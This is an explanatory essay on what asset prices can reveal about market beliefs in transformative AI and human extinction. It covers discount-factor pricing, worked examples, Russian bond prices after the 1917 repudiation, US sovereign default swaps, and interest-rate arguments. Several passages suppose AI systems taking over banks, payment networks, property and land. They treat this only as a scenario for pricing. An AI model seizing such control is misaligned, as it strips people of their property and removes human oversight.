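# What asset prices can say about AI when nobody collects after a catastrophe

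## How a price carries beliefs, and which futures it leaves out

The price of a bond, a share or an option depends on what people expect to happen before it pays out, so economists have long used asset prices as evidence about those expectations. The difference in yield between ordinary US Treasury bonds and Treasury bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices gives a rough measure of the inflation that investors expect. Prices of share index options give a spread of likely index levels, and prices in prediction markets give rough odds on elections. Researchers have recently tried to infer market beliefs about artificial intelligence (AI) in the same way. They are mostly interested in transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy or human prospects as much as the industrial revolution did, for good or ill.

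Some people who study AI expect it to speed up economic growth several times over, and some (often the same people) think it might also end in doom: human extinction, or an AI takeover after which no human holder of an asset collects anything. An investor who expects faster growth can buy assets that would gain from it, but no asset would pay an investor after doom. An asset's price reflects only those futures in which it pays and someone can use the money. Market prices may therefore reveal a good deal about expected growth if people and the financial system survive, but rather little about the chance that they do not. How little depends on which price one looks at, because of the rule economists use to price all assets.

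### The pricing rule

Cochrane, in *Consumption-Based Model and Overview*, the opening chapter of his textbook on asset pricing, derives the rule from the choice of a single saver. She can buy a little more of some asset today. Doing so costs her some consumption now, and the loss she feels is the asset's price times her marginal utility, which is the satisfaction she would get from one more unit of consumption. What she gains is the asset's payoff on the later date times her marginal utility on that date, averaged over everything that might happen and marked down a little because she is impatient. If the gain exceeds the loss she buys more, if it falls short she sells, and she stops when the two are equal. Solving that equality for the price gives

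p = E(m · x), with m = β · u′(consumption on the later date) / u′(consumption today).

Here x is the payoff, E stands for the average weighted by probability, β is a number at or slightly below one that expresses impatience, and u′ is marginal utility. Call one possible way the world may be on a given future date a state. If the list of states is finite, the rule is a plain sum:

price = sum over all states of (probability × m × payoff).

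Economists call m the stochastic discount factor. It is the value today of one extra unit of consumption in a given future state, per unit of that state's probability. It is "stochastic" because it differs from state to state and nobody knows beforehand which value will apply. For simplicity, economists often assume logarithmic utility, which makes marginal utility equal to one divided by consumption. Someone who will be twice as rich then values an extra unit half as much, and someone who will be ten times as rich values it a tenth as much. Cochrane stresses that the same m applies to every asset. Shares, bonds and options have different payoffs, but m depends only on the people who hold them and the state those people are in.

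A bond that pays one unit of consumption in every state has a price equal to the average of m, and its yield is the real interest rate, the interest rate after inflation. If consumption growth follows a bell curve (in logarithms), Cochrane shows that

real interest rate = δ + γ · expected growth − ½ · γ² · variance of growth,

where δ is impatience expressed as a yearly rate and γ measures how fast marginal utility falls as people get richer; with logarithmic utility γ is 1. Impatient people want to consume now, and only a high rate will persuade them to save. People who expect to be richer later have little reason to save either, so expected growth also raises the rate. Uncertainty lowers it, because people put money aside against the bad outcomes.

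Because a price multiplies probability by m, it can't be read directly as a probability. Suppose that consumption will either halve or double, with equal chances. With logarithmic utility and no impatience, a contract that pays 1 if consumption halves costs 0.5 × 2 = 1, and a contract that pays 1 if it doubles costs 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Taken at face value, these prices imply odds of four to one in favour of the bad outcome. Probabilities read from prices this way are called risk-neutral probabilities. *Downside risk neutral probabilities* (Chaigneau and Eeckhoudt, 2016) describes them as taking into account the effect of risk preferences on asset prices. They give more weight to states where people are poor and less to states where they are rich. An AI boom would make people very rich, so prices taken at face value give too low a chance of one, even before anyone considers extinction.

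### Two kinds of zero

Each term in the sum is the product of a state's probability, its discount factor and the asset's payoff in that state. A state therefore adds nothing to the price if its payoff or discount factor is zero, even if investors think it quite likely.

An asset pays nothing in a system failure, a state in which people live but nobody honours financial claims. The discount factor in such a state is still positive and probably large, since people who have lost their savings would badly want an extra unit of consumption. Milder forms of this failure are common in economic history. Barro (2006), in *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century*, counted 60 falls of 15% or more in output per person across 35 countries in the twentieth century, and judged that in 25 of them governments partly defaulted on their short-term debt, mostly through inflation. In the countries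 he could measure, government bills returned an average of 7.5% a year after inflation during the Great Depression but lost 18% a year during the Second World War. A bond that protects its holder in a slump may thus be of little use in a war, when Barro suggested that gold, diamonds and perhaps Swiss bank accounts do better.

Standard theory requires the discount factor, m, to be positive. If m were zero in some state, an asset that paid only in that state would cost nothing today and might pay something later, so investors should take as much of it as they could get. Economists treat such free gains as impossible in a working market. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025, revised July 2026) argue that the more extreme AI scenarios are an exception. Presumably no human investor values a payment that would arrive after human extinction, so an asset that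 paid only then would be worthless and could be free. The paper therefore allows m to be zero or positive.

They also point to the opposite case. If AI let everybody consume without limit, an extra unit of consumption would be worth nothing and m would again be zero. In the formal version of their model, asset holdings stop mattering to anyone's welfare after a random date, and asset prices are the same whether extinction or unlimited plenty arrives on that date. The formula does not include how good or bad life is afterwards. For pricing purposes, a survival state is therefore one in which people are alive, debtors honour financial claims and extra money is still worth having.

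An AI takeover that left some humans alive but without property would not fit neatly under either heading, since the survivors might want money very much. But it would affect prices the same way as extinction, because a future in which no human holder of any asset collects anything contributes zero to every price.

### The ratio of two prices

That a zero discount factor affects all assets together leads to the most useful result in Andrews and Farboodi's paper. Take any asset that pays an amount Y on one future date and nothing at any other time. Split the states into those where m is positive and those where m is zero. The second group contributes nothing, so

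price of Y = P(m > 0) × E(m · Y, given m > 0).

The first factor is the probability that money will still matter to someone on that date. The second is what the asset would cost if investors were certain of it. Now take another asset that pays Y′ on the same date. Its price contains the same first factor, because the date is the same and so is the discount factor. Divide one price by the other and the common factor cancels:

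price of Y / price of Y′ = E(m · Y, given m > 0) / E(m · Y′, given m > 0).

An asset's price level is its price in today's money, and its price ratio is that price divided by the price of another asset paying on the same date. Both depend on what investors believe about the states in which the discount factor is positive, but only the price level also depends on the probability of reaching those states. Andrews and Farboodi use this result to test explanations for price changes after AI news. If a price ratio moves, a change in the probability of a zero discount factor cannot be the whole explanation. They apply the test to US Treasury bonds around the release of new AI models.

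The probability of doom does not cancel when two assets pay on different dates. If investors put the chance of avoiding doom at 70% over ten years and 49% over twenty, the price of a twenty-year bond relative to a ten-year bond is 30% lower than it would be without the risk of doom. Even when the probability of doom does cancel, the relative price still reflects a mixture of beliefs and attitudes to risk. To get a probability from it, a researcher has to assume something about how the value of extra money falls as people get richer.

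### A worked example

Suppose investors see a 60% chance that the world ten years from now is ordinary, with consumption the same as today, a 10% chance of an AI boom that has raised consumption tenfold, and a 30% chance of doom. Utility is logarithmic and nobody is impatient, so m is 1 in the ordinary world, 0.1 in the boom and 0 after doom. A bond pays 1 unit of consumption, and a share in a company that benefits from AI pays 1 in the ordinary world and 20 in the boom.

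| State in ten years | Probability | Consumption (today = 1) | Discount factor | Bond pays | Share pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary world | 60% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AI boom | 10% | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 20 |
| Doom | 30% | none | 0 | nothing of use | nothing of use |

The bond costs 0.6 × 1 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.61. The share costs 0.6 × 1 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 20 = 0.80, which is 1.31 times the price of the bond.

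Dividing each state's contribution to the bond price by 0.61 gives the risk-neutral probabilities, which are 98.4% for the ordinary world, 1.6% for the boom and zero for doom. The figures for the boom and doom are both lower than the actual probabilities. A researcher who knows that consumption would rise tenfold in the boom can correct for this by multiplying the boom's weight by ten. No such correction exists for doom, because its probability is multiplied by zero, so its contribution is zero whatever the probability is.

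If we remove doom and keep the other odds in proportion, the ordinary world has a probability of 6 in 7 and the boom 1 in 7. The bond now costs 0.87 and the share 1.14. Both prices have risen by a factor of 1/0.7, so their ratio is still 1.31. If investors instead put the chance of doom at 90%, with the remaining tenth split six to one as before, the bond would cost about 0.09 and the share about 0.11, and a researcher could not detect the change from the ratio alone. With the right utility function, the researcher can infer from the ratio that the probability of a boom given survival is 14.3%, but not that investors in the original example, who put the chance of doom at 30%, give the boom only a 10% chance overall.

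In the same example, system failure can be priced by comparing assets. Suppose ten of the sixty points that belonged to the ordinary world go to a state in which consumption has halved and neither the bond nor the share pays. The bond then costs 0.51 and the share 0.70. The new state adds nothing to either price, so neither reveals it by itself. A gold coin that is worth 1 in that state, as well as in the ordinary world and the boom, costs 0.71, because the failure state adds 0.1 × 2 × 1. The observable difference of 0.20 between the coin and the bond is the price of insurance against system failure. No asset could give such a price for doom, because nobody could collect the payout.

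### What doom does to the level

In the example, a 30% chance of doom over ten years lowers the price of a bond that pays 1 in ten years from 0.87 to 0.61. This raises its yield from 1.38% to 4.94% a year, continuously compounded, which adds about 3.6 percentage points to the real interest rate. The same chance of doom would add the same amount to the yield of any other bond maturing on that date, whatever the odds among the survival states.

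Andrews and Farboodi's formula for the yield shows why, because the impatience factor β and the probability of still caring about money appear in it only as a product. A 70% chance of surviving ten years is equivalent to a yearly survival chance of 96.5%, or a hazard rate (the chance per year that doom happens if it has not happened yet) of about 3.5%. If people had no fear of doom but were impatient enough to discount each year's consumption by a further factor of 0.965, prices would be exactly the same. People who doubt that they will be around to spend their savings and people who simply prefer to spend now both need a higher return before they will lend.

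Growth can also produce the same prices. If we remove doom from the example again and make consumption 43% higher in both remaining states than in the table, each discount factor falls by 30%, which brings the bond back to 0.61 and the share to 0.80. Someone who saw only the two prices could not tell a 30% chance of extinction from certain survival with 43% higher consumption, or from certain survival with more impatient people. With a γ of 2, which economists often assume, matching a given hazard rate would take only half as much extra growth a year.

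Disasters that people survive have the opposite effect. If the 30% chance of doom is replaced with a 30% chance that consumption halves while the bond still pays in full, the discount factor in that state is 2, the bond costs 1.21, and its yield is about minus 1.9% a year. Andrews and Farboodi carefully separate the two cases. Barro's model depends on the second, in which the fear of surviving a catastrophe in poverty makes safe assets more valuable and pushes interest rates down. Investors who worried more about AI could therefore push bond yields up or down, depending on whether they expected to survive the catastrophe they feared and need the money.

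In theory, then, the prospect of doom affects the level of interest rates but not the ratio. Economists disagree about whether anyone can detect the effect in actual rates, which many other things also move.

### When doom comes out of the boom

Keeping "the other odds in proportion" did a lot of work in the example. It amounts to assuming that the chance of doom has nothing to do with which of the other states would have occurred instead. For AI this is doubtful. An AI system powerful enough to raise consumption tenfold seems a likelier source of catastrophe than one that mostly writes emails, and Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge in a footnote that one might expect faster growth from AI to go together with an earlier end to the period in which money matters. (Their footnote concerns a simplified version of their model, which treats the two as independent.)

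Suppose instead that investors begin with no fear of doom, and expect the ordinary world with a 60% chance and a boom with a 40% chance. The bond costs 0.64, the share 1.40, and the ratio is 2.19. They then come to believe that three quarters of those booms would end in doom. This gives the original odds of 60% for the ordinary world, 10% for a boom and 30% for doom, so the prices are again 0.61 and 0.80, and the ratio falls to 1.31. Investors still expect AI to be just as powerful as before, but they are more frightened of it. An observer who assumed that everyone would survive would instead conclude that the chance of a boom had fallen from 40% to 14%, and might report that investors had lost faith in AI. For the same reason, market prices can make transformative AI look further off than investors believe it to be.

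The algebra of the price ratio still holds in this example. The ratio depends only on beliefs conditional on a positive discount factor, and those beliefs have changed, because booms are now a smaller share of the probability that remains after doom is set aside. But the example shows that the ratio can move without any news about growth, since the only news here was about doom. If doom's 30 points had come from the ordinary world alone, the ratio would have risen from 1.21 to 1.31, which would look like rising optimism.

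The bond yield is a poor guide in this case as well. It rises by only about half a percentage point, against 3.6 points in the proportional case, because states in which people are ten times as rich contributed very little to the bond's price to begin with. An investor who thinks doom will come mostly in worlds that would otherwise have been very rich already places almost no value on a bond's payoff in those worlds, so the extra fear barely changes how much he wants to save. A high probability of doom can therefore have only a modest effect on interest rates, which makes it harder to infer one from the other.

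### Hanson's remark about speculators

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, wrote in late 2013 that "speculative markets wouldn't price in the risk of extinction", because extinction destroys all assets and all investors. He made the remark in passing in *Speculators Foresee No Catastrophe*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He was considering what a study by Pindyck and Wang (2013), *The Economic and Policy Consequences of Catastrophes*, which concerns large losses of capital, output and wealth, implied about much larger ones.

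Pindyck and Wang built a model of an economy whose capital stock suffers sudden losses at random intervals. They chose the frequency and size of the losses to fit US data from 1947 to 2008 on share returns, interest rates, consumption and investment, so that their estimates came from market prices and economic aggregates and not from the historical record of disasters. They found that a loss occurs about every 1.4 years and averages about 4% of capital. The chance of at least one loss greater than a fraction L within T years is, in their model,

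1 − exp(−0.734 × T × (1 − L)^23.17),

which gives 57% for a loss of 15% or more within fifty years.

When Hanson put larger numbers into the formula, the chance of losing more than half of all capital over two centuries came out at 1.6 in a hundred thousand, and the chance of losing 80% at one in a hundred trillion. He then replaced the exponent of 23.17 with 6.27, which Barro and Jin had estimated from actual falls in consumption. That raised the chance of losing half to 85%, but the chance of losing 95% was still one in a million. Hanson asked how likely extinction could be if speculators saw almost no chance of losing 95% of capital.

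Hanson's remark about extinction is right about price ratios, and right that no asset pays out on extinction, but it is too strong if it refers to the price level, since a chance of extinction makes every long bond cheaper in the model above. The inference he then drew is weaker. It assumes that disasters form a continuous series, so that the rarity of losing 95% limits the chance of losing everything. Hanson added that the formula would miss very large disasters if they follow a different pattern from small ones. One of his readers gave the example of nuclear war, in which a small exchange might well be less likely than a ruinous one. An AI takeover might similarly go from no damage to total loss with no smaller losses on the way, and a formula fitted to 4% losses could not detect that risk.

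Hanson also challenged those who disagreed with the low estimates to buy options that pay off in huge disasters. Another reader replied that an option paying $124 if the S&P 500 index of US shares fell by 90% before the end of 2015 would have cost him $0.65. That gives a risk-neutral probability of at most about half a percent, many orders of magnitude above what the formula implies for a loss of that size. Risk aversion might explain part of the gap. If consumption fell by 90% along with the index, logarithmic utility would give a discount factor of 10, which would reduce the half a percent to a real probability of one in two thousand. Other readers doubted that the option would pay at all, since the seller might no longer exist and property rights might not survive the crash. If buyers thought so too, the $0.65 reflected only crashes after which somebody would still settle the contract.

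## When the system fails but investors live: Russian bonds after 1917 and insurance on US government debt

The readers who doubted that anyone would honour an option after a 90% crash were thinking of a system failure, in which people live but their financial claims lapse. Russia had one a century ago. In the winter of 1917–18 the new Soviet government banned dealings in securities and cancelled the Tsars' debts. *Hope Springs Eternal* (Oosterlinck and Bulger, 2016) calls the cancellation one of the biggest sovereign defaults ever. Most holders of Russian securities were still alive. Those in Petrograd (now Saint Petersburg) lost their market altogether, while those in Paris and London could go on trading the same bonds.

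### The exchange in Petrograd

The Petrograd exchange closed in July 1914, and for more than two years brokers traded at private meetings in the city's banks. Lizunov (2023), in *Stock Exchange and Commercial Banks during the First World War*, describes a boom in this unofficial market, with many securities rising by 40 to 100%. War profits were one reason. Another was that the rouble was losing value as goods became more expensive, so people preferred almost anything to cash. Part of the rise therefore reflected distrust of the currency in which the securities were priced, rather than confidence in Russia's future.

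The official exchange reopened on 6 February 1917 by the Western calendar. Prices were still rising on 8 March, when mass unrest began in the city, but fell sharply over the next two days. The last session was on 10 March. Two days later a few members met, agreed to stop dealing, and kept the 10 March prices as the official quotation. Unofficial trading resumed in June and lasted until the Soviet government banned it.

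That ban came in January 1918, which was still 1917 in the Russian calendar. The *Decree on Discontinuance of Interest and Dividend Payments* (1917), issued by the Soviet cabinet, Sovnarkom, stopped payments on shares and bonds and threatened anyone who kept dealing in them with prosecution and the loss of their property. In February the government annulled all shares in banks, and then the state's own bonds. The Central Executive Committee's *Decree on Annulment of State Loans* (1918) cancelled foreign loans "without exception". It let people of small means exchange up to 10,000 roubles of domestic bonds for a new Soviet loan, and provided for short-term Treasury notes to circulate as money without interest.

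Prices in Petrograd moved for two days before the exchange closed, and once dealing became a crime there were no lawful prices. Deseret News' *Moscow Stock Exchange Will Be Soviets' 1st Since 1917* (1990) described the exchange that opened in Moscow in November 1990 as the country's first since the revolution.

### The same bonds in Paris

French savers had bought Russian bonds with their government's encouragement, and 1.6 million of them reported holdings in a 1919 census. Oosterlinck (2004), in *Why Do Investors Still Hope?*, collected daily Paris prices of one of the most widely traded issues, a fifty-year bond of 1906 that paid 5% a year. When rumours spread in mid-January 1918 that Russia would repudiate its debt, the bond's price fell from 56% of face value to 50.75% within a few days. It had recovered by 8 February, when the repudiation decree appeared, and it did not move that day.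 The next day it was 55%.

For the next two years the price never fell below 45% of face value, and in October 1919 it reached 62.5%, even though the issuer had cancelled the bond. By comparison, a German bond that traded in London during the Second World War stayed between 0 and 20%.

Several parties might still pay the bondholders. The White armies, whose leaders promised to honour the debt, might win the civil war, or the Bolsheviks might come to terms with the creditors. New states such as Poland might have to take on a share of the debt, as international lawyers thought they should. France might compensate its own citizens, as it had when Mexico repudiated a loan in the 1860s and it paid them about half of what they had invested.

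To find out which of these hopes mattered, Oosterlinck matched the largest price movements with the news. The bond gained 8.7% in a day in April 1918 on rumours of a counter-revolution, and lost 5.1% when the German parliament adopted the peace treaty with the Soviets. In October 1919 it rose about 8% within three days of a White army's arrival at Orel, on the road to Moscow. Some of the matches make little sense. The price fell 5% on the day a White army took the city of Perm, and rose after the execution of the Tsar. News travelled slowly, important events often coincided, and trading was so thin in some months that the quoted prices may have meant little.

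Oosterlinck and Landon-Lane (2006), in *Hope Springs Eternal*, an article with the same title as the later book, used a more systematic method, structural vector autoregression. It predicts today's prices from earlier ones and treats whatever it fails to predict as a shock. They included a French government bond to represent the whole Paris market, which let them separate shocks to all French bonds from shocks to the Russian bond alone. In 1918 the shocks specific to the Russian bond came mainly from hopes of a bailout, and in 1919 from talks with the Soviets and the fortunes of the White armies. They conclude that the price mostly reflected extreme events that never took place. Economists call this a peso problem, in which a price that was reasonable when people set it can look foolish later because the event that would have justified it did not occur.

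Such an explanation is hard to refute, since almost any price looks reasonable if we assume investors had enough hope. Comparing prices in Paris and London makes it easier to test. From January 1916 to August 1919, wartime rules stopped investors from buying a bond in one city and selling it in the other, so each price reflected only local expectations. Bernal, Oosterlinck and Szafarz (2008), in *Observing bailout expectations during a total eclipse of the sun*, tracked the price of a 1909 Russian bond in both cities.

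| Russian bond of 1909 | Average price in London (% of face value) | Average price in Paris (% of face value) | Correlation of daily returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repudiation (January 1916 to 8 February 1918) | 72.56 | 72.45 | 0.56 |
| After it (to August 1919) | 44.80 | 47.73 | 0.12 |

The prices were practically the same before the repudiation but differed by about three points afterward. Bernal and colleagues attribute the gap to hopes of a French bailout, which British holders had little reason to share. A busier market or faster news in Paris should have produced a gap before the repudiation too. Exchange rates don't easily explain it either, because holders could choose among several currencies for repayment.

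If British holders expected no rescue, the London price implies that the hope of one explains only about three of the 48 points in Paris, and most of the rest must have come from hopes that holders in both cities shared. This is hard to square with Oosterlinck's earlier suggestion that the price most likely stayed high because investors hoped France would take over the debt.

### What a price abroad can record

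After the repudiation, the bond's price in Paris was about two thirds of its earlier average. Investors might have seen a two-thirds chance that the bond would return to its old value and a one-third chance that it would be worth nothing, or they might equally have been sure of getting back two thirds of its old value. We can't tell which from the price alone.

The Paris price is easier to interpret than a Petrograd price would have been. Russian securities made up about 4.5% of French private wealth, so losing them would have made French savers only slightly poorer on average, and their discount factor would have been about the same whether or not Russia paid. An extra unit of consumption was worth far more to a Petrograd family that had lost its shares and its income. A contract that paid the family in that state would have been expensive, if anybody could have sold it.

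The Russian case therefore supports the idea that a price can reflect the failure of one system only if people trade in another system that survives. But prices inside the failing system can move beforehand, as they did in Petrograd in March 1917. The outside price also reflects the outside system's troubles. Russian bonds fell sharply in Paris during the German offensive of March 1918, although nothing in Russia explained the fall. Oosterlinck suggests that if the Germans had taken Paris, bondholders would have needed cash to flee and France could no longer have afforded to compensate them.

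A price set outside the failed system also applies only to investors who can collect outside it. After the Russian Empire fell, the Soviets agreed to pay German holders of its bonds in gold, and Japan's government bought the bonds back from its own citizens without loss to them, but French holders received very little.

### Insurance on the US government

Holders of Russian bonds found out what their claims were worth after the event, whereas investors in US government debt can buy insurance beforehand. Under a credit default swap (CDS), the buyer pays a yearly premium and the seller compensates the buyer if the borrower defaults. Traders quote the premium in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, so insuring €10 million of debt at 50 basis points costs €50,000 a year.

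A committee of market participants decides whether a default has occurred, and ISDA's *CDS on US Sovereign Debt* (2023), a guide from the trade association for derivatives, defers to its rulings. If the answer is yes, the seller pays the difference between the face value of the debt and the market price of the cheapest eligible Treasury bond. Roughly, then,

yearly premium = risk-neutral chance of default in a year × (1 − price of the cheapest eligible bond),

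with the bond's price as a fraction of its face value. If that bond would trade at 60 cents on the dollar, a premium of 37 basis points implies a risk-neutral chance of about 0.9% a year. At 95 cents it implies 7.4%.

Insurance on US government debt usually pays in euros. A US default would probably weaken the dollar, so a payout in dollars would be worth less just when the buyer needed it. A Russian investor in 1917 would have wanted payment in francs for much the same reason. For governments whose contracts trade in more than one currency, *Sovereign Credit Risk and Exchange Rates* (Augustin, Chernov and Song, 2018) uses the difference between the premiums to estimate how investors expect default and devaluation to be related.

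Premiums for insurance on US debt were tiny before the 2008 financial crisis and afterwards rose to at least a hundred times their earlier level. Since then, they have jumped mostly when Congress delayed raising the debt ceiling, the legal limit on federal borrowing. *Don't believe the U.S. default-fear hype* (Barr, 2011) reported that in May 2011 premiums on the shorter contracts nearly tripled, while those on the more heavily traded five-year contract remained stable. By early May 2023 the one-year premium had risen by 146 basis points, which MSCI's *The CDS Market's View on US Default* attributes almost entirely to a higher chance of default.

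The Chicago Fed's *What Does the CDS Market Imply for a U.S. Default?* (2023) attributes part of the high 2023 premiums to the low prices of long-term Treasury bonds, which would have made the payout larger than in 2011 or 2013. This account and MSCI's can both be right, because MSCI explains the rise within 2023, when bond prices changed little, while the Chicago Fed compares 2023 with earlier episodes.

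The pattern in 2025 was similar. In November, during the longest government shutdown in US history, which did not involve the debt ceiling, the five-year premium fell to 37 basis points, its lowest since February, according to New India Abroad's *US government credit default swap spreads tick lower* (2025). Other worries can also raise the premium. RSM's *Credit default swaps and the sell America trade* reports that it rose by about 20 basis points when investors sold US assets during a trade conflict.

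The short contracts seem mainly to reflect the risk that interest will be paid a few days late, which is far less serious than the end of the financial system. But the premium on longer contracts has stayed well above zero between these episodes. In *A Macrofinance View of U.S. Sovereign CDS Premiums*, Chernov, Schmid and Schneider (2020) ask whether it reflects the chance of a fiscal default, which they define as a state in which the government can no longer balance its budget by raising taxes or letting inflation erode its debt. For a company, traders can work out a fair premium by comparing its bonds with Treasuries, which they treat as safe. The earlier working paper of the same title points out that this method fails for US debt, because Treasuries are themselves the usual benchmark and there is no safer dollar bond to compare them with.

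Chernov and colleagues therefore built a model of the whole economy, in which government policy determines debt, taxes, inflation and growth together, and found that the premium reflects the risk-adjusted probability of a fiscal default. If people would value an extra unit of consumption twice as highly after a fiscal default, the risk-adjusted 0.9% a year in the example above corresponds to a real probability of less than half a percent.

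### Who would pay

The formula for the premium assumes that the seller always pays. Most sellers are banks and investment funds, and many own Treasuries, borrow against them or lend to others who do. A seller could easily cover a missed interest payment that Congress fixed within a week. If the US government could not pay its debts for years, the seller might fail too.

Suppose investors put the chance of default at 1% a year, expect a loss of 40 cents on the dollar, and value a dollar after a default twice as much as a dollar today. The insurance premium would then be 0.01 × 0.4 × 2, or 80 basis points. If they think half of those defaults would leave the sellers unable to pay, the premium drops to 40 basis points. If they think every default would, it drops to zero, even though they now expect a worse outcome. A falling premium could mean that investors feel safer or that they have stopped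 trusting the insurance.

Payment in euros protects the buyer against a weak dollar but not against the seller's bankruptcy. Collateral the seller hands over in advance helps more, unless it consists of Treasury bonds. A German holder of such a contract is in a worse position than the French holder of a Russian bond, because the Paris exchange did not depend on Russian debt the way banks everywhere depend on US debt.

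### What still pays

People still need food and shelter after a system failure, so anything that still provides them, or that others will accept in exchange, becomes more valuable. In the earlier example, a 10% chance of system failure made a gold coin worth 0.20 more than a bond. Economists could in principle detect fear of such a failure by comparing the prices of gold, farmland, stored goods or foreign assets with those of domestic bonds, but fear of doom would not create such a gap.

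The Russian experience suggests some caution about which assets to put on the list. Whether the new government could reach an asset mattered more than whether it was a financial claim or a physical thing. Lizunov notes that in December 1917 the Soviet government ordered the confiscation of gold coins and bars in bank safes. The Marxists Internet Archive's *Soviet History* includes a decree nationalising the merchant fleet and a law on the socialisation of land, both from February 1918. A landowner who had sold his bonds to buy more land would have gained nothing, but gold kept outside the banks or an account in Zurich might have helped him.

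An AI takeover could count as either a system failure or doom. If AI systems took control of banks, payment networks and property registers but left people to farm and trade among themselves, it would be a system failure. Bonds would be worthless, but tools, food and perhaps gold would be worth a great deal, so investors who feared this outcome would pay more for those goods today. If the AI systems controlled all property, the takeover would count as doom for pricing purposes, even if people survived.

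In cases between the two, the effect on prices depends on how badly people would need the money multiplied by the chance that they would keep the asset. With the same 10% chance of failure, consumption might fall to a tenth of today's level, making the discount factor 10, and a holder might have a one in ten chance of keeping her coin. The coin would then be worth 0.1 × 10 × 0.1 = 0.10 more than the bond, half the difference in the milder case. With a one in a hundred chance of keeping it, the difference would shrink to 0.01, too small to distinguish from ordinary movements in the gold price. These figures also assume that the coin would buy as much as before, but it would probably buy less if few people had food to sell.

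Even a large gap would be hard to trace to AI. Fear of inflation, war or a US fiscal default would also raise the price of gold relative to Treasury bonds, and the ratio alone would not show the cause. Land is a doubtful indicator for a further reason, since AI systems might take it first for power stations and data centres.

The comparison between Paris and London avoided most of this ambiguity because the bond was identical in both places and only the holders' prospects differed. A similar comparison might work for a takeover confined to one country, if claims on that country kept trading abroad. Their price would then depend, as the price of the Russian bonds did, on whether people expected the old order to return or somebody else to pay. A worldwide takeover would leave no exchange abroad where they could trade, and investors who expected one would have no reason to prefer a claim in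 Zurich to one in New York.

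## Does a chance of extinction raise the long-term real interest rate?

Investors who expected a worldwide takeover would have no reason to prefer one claim to another, but they would have less reason to save. If enough people saved less, borrowers would have to offer lenders more, and the real interest rate would rise. In January 2023 the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish applied this idea to AI in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers worry about risks from AI. They argued that an AI boom and human extinction should both raise long-term real rates. Because those rates were low, they concluded that investors did not seem to expect transformative AI for decades. The post became a paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), which they were still revising in June 2026.

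### How the risk of death enters the rate

The argument starts from the same saver as Cochrane's, except that she may die. If she lends one unit of consumption for a year at a real interest rate of r, she gets back 1 + r units, provided she is still alive. She wants to lend neither more nor less when

1 = β · s · E[u′(consumption next year) / u′(consumption this year)] · (1 + r),

where β is impatience, as before, and s is her chance of surviving the year. Economists call this condition the Euler equation. In the simplest model a single household stands for the whole economy, so its death is human extinction, and 1 − s is the hazard rate of doom.

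If growth is certain, the Euler equation reduces to a simpler formula, the Ramsey rule:

real interest rate = δ + h + γ · growth.

Here h is the hazard rate, while δ (impatience) and γ (how fast marginal utility falls as people get richer) are the same as in Cochrane's formula. Most textbooks write the rule without h. Chow and colleagues include it in δ, which has the same effect on prices.

People who expect to become rich or to die soon have little use for savings, so both prospects raise the real interest rate. Uncertainty about growth lowers it, as in Cochrane's formula. AI that might make people much richer or much poorer could therefore lower rates even if it raised expected growth.

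With logarithmic utility and impatience of 1% a year, the Ramsey rule gives a real interest rate of 2% when consumption grows by 1% a year. Following earlier work on explosive growth, Chow and colleagues use growth of 30% a year as the benchmark for transformative AI that goes well, which raises the rate to 31% under the rule. Real rates in the data for their post never went above 5%. For extinction risk to have as large an effect while growth stayed at 2%, people would have to believe the world had a more than one-in-five chance of ending each year.

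Chow and colleagues also checked whether the rule holds in models where people differ. When people face personal income risks that they can't insure, they save more as a precaution, which lowers the interest rate. In a standard model with such risks, the interest rate still rises with growth and with the hazard rate. Models with overlapping generations of young workers and retired savers give much the same result. In every model they considered, a higher risk of death raises the interest rate, but higher growth doesn't always do so.

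### Growth and interest rates in the data

Testing the growth half of the argument requires a measure of real interest rates. This is difficult because most bonds pay a fixed amount of money, so a researcher has to subtract from their yields the inflation that investors expected when they bought them. Earlier studies often estimated expected inflation from past inflation, which can be far off when inflation is changing quickly. Chow and colleagues used bonds whose payments rise with prices, such as TIPS, the US Treasury's version. For a larger sample, they subtracted professional forecasters' ten-year inflation forecasts from ordinary bond yields. They then removed an estimate of default risk based on credit default swap premiums.

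They compared these rates with ten-year growth forecasts from the same survey of forecasters, which covers 89 countries. One percentage point more expected growth went with a real rate about 0.6 points higher for inflation-linked bonds, but only 0.2 points higher for the rates built from inflation forecasts. They trusted comparisons of changes more, which are less sensitive to errors in the level of a country's rate. When forecasters raised expected growth by one point, the real rate rose by about half a point on average, with estimates ranging from 0.2 to 1.

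A half-point rise in real rates for each point of expected growth is half what logarithmic utility implies. If that relationship held at any pace of growth, a jump in expected growth from 2% to 30% would raise real rates by about 15 points instead of 28, which would still be far beyond anything in the data. But nobody can check whether it would hold, because no country in the sample expected growth anywhere near 30%. Growth forecasts also explained only 1% to 10% of the variation in rate changes.

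Forecasts might be wrong, so the paper also compares real rates with the growth that followed. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher ten-year real rates went with faster growth over the next ten years. The evidence is weaker than the number of data points suggests, because the ten-year periods overlap and the four economies tend to boom and slump together. The November 2023 version mentioned a planned test of cause and effect based on announcements of new patents, but had no results yet.

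Andrews and Farboodi note that economists who used shorter-term interest rates or other measures of inflation had found a modest or even negative relationship between growth and real rates. Chow and colleagues attribute part of the conflict to the time horizon. Over a year or two, a central bank that raises interest rates slows the economy, so high rates coincide with low growth. Over ten years or more, prices and wages have time to adjust, and the effect of growth on saving should dominate. The argument therefore applies only to long-term rates.

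### Do people who expect to die save less?

The effect of extinction risk is much harder to test, because nobody has a reliable record of how that risk has changed. Chow and colleagues instead looked at how individuals respond to news about their own life expectancy. In Malawi, families saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy in their area. In another experiment there, people who had underestimated their life expectancy invested more in farming and livestock after researchers gave them accurate estimates. In the United States, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to about 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

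The two Malawian studies are more useful than the evidence on education, because education is an odd form of saving. A student who expects to die young loses most of the return on a degree but could still put the money into a house for his family, so a fall in education spending doesn't show that people spend more on themselves. Extinction would also kill the heirs, so its effect on saving ought to be stronger than in these studies, if people believed in the danger as firmly as a patient believes a diagnosis.

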